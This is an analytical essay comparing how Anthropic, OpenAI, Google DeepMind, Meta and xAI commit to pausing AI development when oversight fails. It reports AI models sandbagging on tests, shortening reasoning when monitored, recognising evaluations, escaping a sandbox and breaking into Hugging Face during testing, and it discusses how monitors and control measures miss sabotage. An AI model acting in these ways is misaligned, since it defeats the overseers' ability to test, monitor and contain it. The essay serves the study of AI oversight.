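Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (nine times nine). Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

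Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice. Version 3.0 left unclear whether it meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate of progress, compared with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest rate Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

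The addition makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it at its old level. Progress would then be twice as fast as expected without AI, which would satisfy version 3.1's comparison. It would not satisfy version 3.4's, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that in such a case the trend might simply continue, while the threshold is supposed to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

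That makes sense for a warning about runaway progress, but less sense as a trigger for limits on unsupervised research. In the example, AI would produce half of all progress, and reviewers would have to check all of that work whether or not total progress was speeding up. The threshold would then apply only if AI fully replaced the research staff.

### Public goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, gives more detail on the plans in the middle column. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will openly grade itself. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to reach it.

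The goals can still be more specific than anything in the policy itself. One goal archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants combined in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it was moderately confident of success. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September.

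That goal had a date, a test and a published result, which is much more than most safety promises offer. But it concerned people misusing a model to build chemical or biological weapons, so meeting it does not help show that the model is aligned. If Anthropic had missed the goal, the only consequence would have been an entry in the next Risk Report.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic now uses Risk Reports to make the argument that the old affirmative case would have contained. It must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. It must also explain any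 changes to its safeguards since the last report.

Version 2 required adequate safeguards to be in place first, and the reports have replaced that condition with an obligation to disclose. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may use a significantly riskier model internally and has 30 days from determining that the model is riskier to publish an analysis. It can also depart from the safeguards described in a report as long as it tracks and reports the departure, although it should try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

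Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For the latter claim, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, and its alignment assessment. It claims only that a catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be prevented if such misalignment exists. The limitations it lists include that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

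OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can hide its ability from tests, which suggests that the first claim might become untenable. If it did, Anthropic would have to say so in the next report, or sooner if it deployed a significantly more capable model. It could then argue that the remaining claims were enough or that the benefits outweighed the extra risk. The policy sets no number of failed claims at which the company must stop.

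Anthropic may also argue from marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. A report that relies partly on this argument must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

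The marginal-risk argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. Someone who can't get help with a weapon from one model may get it from a rival developer's model, so withholding one model may change little. Sabotage is different because stopping one model doesn't lead another to commit sabotage in its place. Suppose four developers each run a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through sabotage. The combined chance is 3.9 percent, and it falls to 3.0 percent if one developer stops. A marginal-risk argument about misalignment therefore needs another basis, such as the claim that the developer's safety research makes its rivals' models safer.

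### When Anthropic owes a delay

The only commitments to delay in version 3.4 are in Appendix A, which covers three scenarios. In each, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated R&D threshold.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have established | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
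| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

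Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to build a highly capable model, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. Under Appendix A, Anthropic would not have to delay, even without convincing evidence that its own model is aligned, because it has no clear lead and can't show that every competitor has strong safety measures. If the careless rival dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one before going ahead. A single developer with weak protections is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its duty, although the company's stated fear was that such developers would set the pace.

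Under Appendix A, missing evidence about competitors also leaves Anthropic free to continue, because both duties to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. *Core views on AI safety*, by contrast, treated missing evidence as a reason for caution.

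A delay can also end before anyone has solved the safety problem. When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to delay ends if it no longer believes that lead is significant, for example because a rival has caught up.

These commitments also do not depend directly on whether oversight is working. If Anthropic's monitors began missing half of all planted sabotage by a model that had not crossed the automated R&D threshold, Appendix A would not require a delay.

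Readers of version 3.0 noticed how narrow the commitments were, and Anthropic responded by adding two sentences in version 3.1. They say that the commitments do not prevent Anthropic from holding back a model in other circumstances, and that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the scenarios do not cover. Anthropic said this clarified what had always been true. The addition confirms that the company may pause, but does not add any situation in which it must.

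### The threshold in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met the automated R&D threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the sequence through the company's stock market listing filings. On 2 November, the company wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The 9 November safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, states that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

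METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned Anthropic's earlier judgement. Anthropic had written in its August report that leading indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

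METR also estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, gave her personal reading of the public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

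The declaration brings the plans in the middle column into force, but its effect on Appendix A is unclear. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, while the declaration was about the company's expected pace of progress and did not name a model. Even if Anthropic counts a future model as highly capable, it would still need clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to demonstrate.

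In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. On 30 November, it announced that it would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late. Version 3.4 permits such a delay but does not require it in most circumstances. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei attributed the delay to higher internal standards and said that no incident had prompted it.

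Anthropic has said it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new generations of models without meaningful human oversight. It is considering updating the policy to preserve human control over frontier development, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Such an update would come closer to a fallback clause for oversight than anything in version 3.4.

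### The dispute over version 3

Defenders of the change can cite reasons other than competition. Williams and Freund noted the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, and Anthropic said in February that it could no longer rule out AI R&D-4 without subjective judgement. If the company had kept a promise it expected to abandon under pressure, outsiders might have relied on it until it failed. Announcing the change in advance at least gave governments and the public a chance to respond.

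Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when stopping requires a sacrifice. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included version 3 in a list of decisions he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated mission. He said that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied to him at length, listing decisions that had required Anthropic to make sacrifices, such as delaying Mythos, filtering aggressively for biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The exchange appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on thezvi. The post accepts that these decisions involved sacrifices but suggests that other considerations had forced several of them.

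Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety. It doesn't answer the criticism that the company can now decide case by case whether to do so, when the old policy was meant to commit it in advance. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and reserved the right to amend it, so the change broke no formal rule. But the change removed the commitment that distinguished the policy from a statement of good intentions, before the situation Anthropic feared had arisen.

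The competition argument also supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. The company could have kept its promise to pause and added an exception for cases where it can show that pausing alone would hand the lead to careless rivals. It would then have needed evidence about competitors in order to continue. Version 3 requires that evidence before Anthropic has to delay, so when the facts are unclear, Anthropic continues. The company could reply that rivals hide their plans, which would make such an exception almost impossible to use, but the same secrecy makes the duties in Appendix A almost impossible to trigger.

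### The old clause and the new one compared

Neither clause is very specific. Version 1 had rules that outsiders could have checked, given the test records, but version 2 replaced most of them with arguments that Anthropic assessed itself. Version 3.4 sets a numerical threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, but METR could not settle whether Anthropic had reached it in July, even with access to private data. The public has even less to go on, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster but accepted that they make METR's work harder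 to check. Appendix A adds terms that the policy leaves undefined, such as "soon" and "significant lead".

Both clauses are also only weakly binding, because Anthropic can rewrite its policy. Under version 3.4, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but outsiders can't block the changes. The current policy binds the company somewhat more firmly on procedure. If Anthropic withholds important information from the public version of a Risk Report on a highly capable model, at least one external reviewer must see that information and publish an assessment. About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

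The new clause is probably more credible than the old one, mainly because it demands less. Anthropic must delay only when it has a clear lead, and so loses less by waiting, or when its relevant rivals have already accepted the burden of strong safeguards. The old clause would have required it to stop even with a careless rival close behind. The change may also have made Anthropic more willing to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Such a declaration could have stopped training under the old policy, but in November, under version 3.4, Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast. However, it did so in a filing to investors, and companies preparing to sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks early, so the declaration is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if the threshold required it to stop.

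## When OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI say they would stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, still contains the kind of promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. OpenAI has said it will "halt further development" if a model reaches the most dangerous level the company defines. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published conditions for stopping. Most of these conditions concern what a model could help people do, and few cover a model that people can no longer check.

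### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, for example by helping people with only basic training make known biological weapons. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by planning and carrying out novel cyberattacks on well-defended targets when given a single broad instruction. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them in place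 during development, even if it doesn't plan a release.

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what would be sufficient for a Critical model. So in all three areas, it wrote that it would halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures. OpenAI would still need safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but its own leadership decides what is sufficient.

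OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. If it does so in time, the halt never takes effect. The rule therefore works mainly as a deadline for writing new rules, which is useful but much weaker than a firm commitment to halt.

The rule nearly applied in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not formally classified the model as Critical. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that those requirements supplied the missing Critical standard, but outsiders can't check this against the April 2025 text, which contains no such standard.

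### Research automation as a trigger

OpenAI gives failing oversight as a reason for the Critical threshold in only one of the three areas, self-improvement. It warns that a major acceleration of AI research could create new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, faster than its current oversight practices could identify and mitigate them.

A model can cross this threshold in two ways. It can become a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which OpenAI gives no test. Or it can produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks per generation in 2024. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, would correspond to roughly ten weeks per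 generation.

The second route is slow to trigger because the pace must be sustained. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could build about three generations of models, at four weeks each, before it had to conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Each generation might help build the next, and reviewers would have only a few weeks to examine each one.

OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI's table requires only security controls for such a model, and these mainly protect the model and the company's systems from attackers and insiders. A model rated High in cybersecurity, however, must also have safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. An AI research assistant that is poor at hacking could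 therefore do much of OpenAI's research without triggering that requirement, although its errors might be just as hard to find.

### What OpenAI would accept if monitoring failed

OpenAI can use one or more of five claims to show that a High model won't cause severe harm through misalignment. The table gives examples of evidence OpenAI might offer for each.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
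|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to act alone | Tests show that it cannot carry out the dangerous task without human direction |
| It has good values | Testers cannot provoke deception or harmful actions, and records of past use show no significant failures |
| It follows instructions | Large-scale use or realistic tests show that it consistently does what users want |
| Oversight is reliable | Monitors catch a high share of the harmful actions of a model trained to misbehave, and people act on the warnings in time |
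| It is contained | Attempts to break through its restrictions fail |

Together, the claims must cover every plausible known route to severe harm. Losing oversight would not automatically require OpenAI to stop, because if monitors became unreliable, it could rely more on containment or on evidence of good values. This design is reasonable when the claims fail for different reasons, since a strong sandbox still offers protection when nobody can read the model's reasoning.

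OpenAI's experience in 2026 weakened several of these claims. One of its models could work alone for very long periods, so the company could no longer rely on its models lacking autonomy. The same model found a way out of its sandbox, which undermined containment. When told to, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, which makes tests of its values less informative. It was also harder to monitor than its predecessor.

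OpenAI has a partial answer for models that underperform on purpose. In a separate list of risks it was still studying, it proposed either finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming a "conservative upper bound" on the model's ability. The second option puts the burden of proof on the company, which would have to apply stronger safeguards to a model that might be hiding its ability. OpenAI did not explain how to calculate the bound. If testers can't tell how much a model is underperforming, any figure they choose is a guess, and a cautious enough guess could place every new model at the Critical level.

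*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the misalignment safeguards. This is still unclear. OpenAI asks for monitors with a "high recall rate", meaning they catch a large share of harmful actions, but it does not say whether 80 percent would be enough or 99 percent would be required. The company also calls its examples illustrative, and under certain conditions it may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

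### A second OpenAI policy describes the loss of oversight

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It sorts models into three tiers for the risk of losing control, based on their autonomy and capacity for deception. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade various detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A Tier 3 model is so stealthy that its overseers can no longer reliably tell, even by reading its reasoning, whether it is escaping their control.

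Tier 3 explicitly describes failed oversight, and Tier 2 could serve as an early warning. Astra already shows parts of Tier 2, since it can shorten its reasoning on forbidden tasks when it knows a monitor is reading. However, monitors that also see its actions still worked in most of OpenAI's tests, so Astra does not clearly meet the whole definition.

OpenAI attaches no specific action to any of these tiers. Its general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If it judges the risk acceptable, it may approve continued development and internal use. A Tier 3 model does not automatically pose an unacceptable risk, so the company would have to decide whether a model it could not reliably monitor was still safe enough. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement.

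The document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to internal use that could lead a model to circumvent oversight. That leaves a gap, because a company might first lose oversight of an unreleased model that is helping to build its successor. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the newer document does not replace the older promise to halt.

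### The rewrite promised in August

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons: Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the second model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

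That explanation shows a problem with any clause that takes effect only above a certain capability. If the company underestimates a model's capability, it won't apply the safeguards meant for that model. Applying the safeguards to a whole class of models by default avoids the problem, and OpenAI has moved in that direction. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards, and all evaluations that involve tools.

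The new monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

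Under this small fallback clause, an unexplained alert counts as a real one, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. But suspicious activity could continue for up to an hour before anyone had to stop it, and the long-running model needed only an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox. The rule also can't help if the monitor raises no alert, as would happen if oversight failed completely.

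OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. It has instead published guidelines for training runs and begun to apply parts of them.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where accidents can be catastrophic. Operators in those industries have to argue that their systems are safe, and regulators don't have to prove them dangerous.

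In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." If companies followed this rule, a run would stop by default unless somebody had made the case for continuing, so nobody would need to prove that oversight had failed to stop it.

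OpenAI divided its guidelines into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of technical safeguard.

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. They should clean the training data, using both AI agents and manual review, and penalise models that try to hack a test environment. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, since a model punished for incriminating reasoning might learn to leave it out.
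- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model taken from the training run, and fix the weaknesses they find. They should also test every service that the model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch a high share of misaligned actions, alert a person on call, and be able to pause the run automatically before it causes harm.

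To help show whether test evidence can be trusted, OpenAI suggested that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set specific thresholds for blocking them. It did not propose a number, and choosing one would be difficult. In OpenAI's own study of six models, published in November, the models wrote that they were being tested in 57 to 84 percent of runs of one test. A limit of 50 percent on that test would have blocked all six models, while a limit of 90 percent would have blocked none, even though the results were clearly distorted.

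According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the operational guidelines say that several senior people should review the safety case, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews.

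An individual veto is formally a strong rule, because a single sceptic can stop a run that everybody else supports. Its value depends on whether reviewers can use it without damaging their own careers. All the named reviewers work for the company, and some are responsible for delivering new models. The performance reviews could encourage managers to prepare a careful safety case, but also to classify an incident as minor.

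OpenAI also proposed that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, for example because it arrived at night. Acknowledging an alert does not resolve it, so August's stricter rule, which requires staff to show that an alert is false, remains important.

For investigations, OpenAI recommended keeping records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, can alter. It also wants developers to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went. A model might have written training data for other models or graded their answers, and its faults could persist in them after it was shut down. Without records of those uses, developers would not know which later models to retrain.

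OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. An aircraft manufacturer can test a part until it fails and expect identical parts to behave similarly, but an AI developer can't assume that a more capable model will have the same weaknesses as the last one it tested, and may not know which new abilities to look for.

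This is a fair description of the problem, but it weakens the rule. If a full safety case is only an aspiration, a run can continue with a document that falls short of one, and OpenAI has not published a minimum standard for that document. A developer that can't argue convincingly that its next model is safe could instead wait for that reason, which is how a fallback clause is meant to work.

The guidelines also cover only the RL stage, so they do not apply to releases or internal use. They would not stop a company from pretraining a much larger model, even though greater general ability may be what makes models harder to monitor.

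### From guidelines to controls

OpenAI has put some of the guidelines into practice. In November 2026, it introduced Control Room, a system that can stop research jobs centrally. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room whenever the job requests output. Once OpenAI orders a job to stop, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, every request is refused.

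An instruction to stop might not reach all research code, because many teams run their own and change it often. Policies tend not to address this problem. OpenAI's Control Room solves it by putting the stop switch in the shared software that every job needs to use a model. It can confirm that a safety case has been approved, but not that the argument in it is sound.

Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. During research, when OpenAI is least certain about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains its most capable models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls on the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI also wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should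 not rely on sandboxes alone.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the guidelines would be enough but considers them far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implements them. OpenAI has also admitted outside assessors. As well as Apollo Research, thezvi lists METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments will complement OpenAI's safety cases. Outsiders might find a flaw that the company's own reviewers missed, but OpenAI's guidelines give the veto to its own managers.

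### Google DeepMind and the limits of reading a model's reasoning

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches those levels.

Google DeepMind's promise to stop became weaker between the first two versions of its framework. In 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version said only that its response plan "may involve" putting them on hold until it could apply adequate safeguards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes the rule that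 "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the company's AGI Safety Council, approve the plan.

Google DeepMind covers models that might undermine human control in a separate, exploratory part of the framework. There, the company looks for instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out which steps, such as hiding its intentions, would help it reach a goal. A model reaches the first of two levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. At that level, Google DeepMind considers automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning a good candidate for a safeguard.

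At the second level, a model could undermine control even with such monitoring in place. This is the clearest trigger for lost oversight in any of the four companies' texts, because the company defines it by the failure of a named oversight method. But the company does not say what it would do if a model reached this level. In its 2025 framework, it wrote only that additional safeguards "may be warranted" once people can no longer effectively monitor a model's reasoning, and that developing them is an area of active research.

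The third version of Google DeepMind's framework filled part of the gap for AI that does AI research. The company already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical levels. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for machine learning research. This avoids a weakness of OpenAI's 2025 framework, which requires only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement. Google DeepMind still decides the outcome of each review, and it has published no score that would force it to refuse release or internal use.

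Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, gives a fuller answer to what happens if assisted oversight fails. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks. The paper proposes two lines of defence. In the first, the company uses AI to help people judge a model's work, then trains the model on those judgements to align it. In the second, the company assumes that this may have failed and treats the model as a possible internal threat, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

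The second line can work when the first does not, because recognising a dangerous action can be easier than judging difficult research. A monitor may detect that a model has copied its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) even if nobody can follow the model's mathematics. Access controls and monitors help less against bad research. A model asked to design safety tests for its successor could leave out a crucial test using only its ordinary permissions, and no single action would look suspicious. The paper is a research agenda, not a company policy, so it does not commit Google to pausing if both lines fail.

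### Meta's test for stopping

In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. Meta would not release a model that fell below that level but still gave significant help towards such an outcome. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

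These are misuse risks, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. If a Meta model secretly planted flaws in its successor's code, that would count only if the flaws led to one of the listed catastrophes. Losing the ability to judge the model's work would not count at all.

The word "uniquely" also narrows the trigger. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would not be what made the catastrophe possible, so Meta could continue. The trigger therefore counts only marginal risk, and like Anthropic's marginal-risk argument, this approach applies better to misuse than to sabotage.

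Meta updated its policy in April 2026, when it released its Muse Spark model, and the update appears to cover loss of control as well. The 2025 text therefore shows how Meta first approached the question, but it may not describe what Meta would do now.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI went further than Meta by including loss of control in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, and it set a number. It would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

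MASK first establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation. If the model contradicts its belief, the answer counts as a lie. This sensibly separates lying from ignorance, because a model that sincerely repeats a mistake does not count as dishonest.

xAI's limit on dishonesty rules out very little, since a model that lied on 499 of 1,000 questions would pass. Its misuse limit, for answering restricted questions such as those about weapons, was ten times stricter, at fewer than 1 in 20. A coding assistant that lied about its work in a third of the cases where it had a reason to would be useless as an unsupervised researcher, but it would meet the dishonesty limit.

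The test covers lies that the prompt encourages, so it gives little information about a model that hides a goal of its own. A stricter number would not fix this larger problem. A model that recognises the test could behave honestly until it was over. A perfectly honest model would score zero on dishonesty even if its research contained mistakes that nobody at xAI could find.

The limit also applies to deployment, so a model that failed could still be trained further. xAI did say it might temporarily shut down a running system if letting it continue would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. The shutdown would give the company time to work out a more targeted response. This emergency measure depends on xAI noticing the danger first.

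### The clauses side by side

The table compares each company's text with the five parts of a fallback clause. OpenAI has two rows because its 2026 guidelines work differently from its 2025 framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed their policies since the dates shown.

| Company and text | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Action | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
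| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches the Critical level in weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Halt further development | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| OpenAI, safety-case guidelines (September 2026) | Any frontier RL run | Structured safety documentation, with no published minimum | The run does not continue | Several senior managers, each with a veto | They approve the documentation |
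| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | An alert threshold, or reasoning that people can't monitor | A safety case for models at critical levels; none stated for lost monitoring | Possible hold for an alert threshold; possible extra safeguards for lost monitoring | Internal councils | Adequate safeguards are in place |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe through cyberattacks or weapons | Meta's assessment that it can't reduce the risk | Stop development | Senior Meta staff | Implied: the risk can be reduced |
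| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Dishonesty in at least half of cases on MASK | The MASK score | Do not deploy | xAI | The score falls below the limit |

The differences matter most when oversight fails before the model becomes dangerous in other ways. Suppose each company plants sabotage in its models' work to test its monitors, and the monitors catch half of it with the new model, down from 95 percent with the previous one. The new model is no better at hacking or designing weapons, and it has not yet sped up AI research enough to cross a threshold.

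OpenAI would not have to halt under its 2025 framework, because the model is not at the Critical level. Under the newer guidelines, any reviewer could veto the next RL run, and the result would give them a good reason to, but they could also approve it. Google DeepMind might conclude that the model had reached the company's second level of instrumental reasoning, and would then consider safeguards it has not yet specified. Meta's 2025 text would not apply. xAI could release the model as long as it lied on fewer than half of the questions.

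## Limiting models to work that people can check

A company whose monitors start missing sabotage could limit the model to work that people can still check, instead of halting it or carrying on as before. Oversight rarely fails on every kind of work at once. Reviewers who can no longer judge a model's research plans may still be able to check its proofs, so the company could let the model write proofs and have people write the research plans.

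The planted-error test from the invented clause could determine which work the model keeps doing. Suppose reviewers find 95 of 100 planted errors in code but only 40 of 100 in research plans. With the clause's pass mark of 90, the model would keep writing code but stop writing research plans until reviewers reached that mark. A limit like this disrupts much less work than a pause, so managers have less reason to resist it. They also have a reason to improve the reviewers' tools, because the model can resume each kind of work that passes.

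### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer might need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but it can confirm them almost instantly by multiplying. Such work suits a model that nobody fully trusts, because the check doesn't depend on the model's motives.

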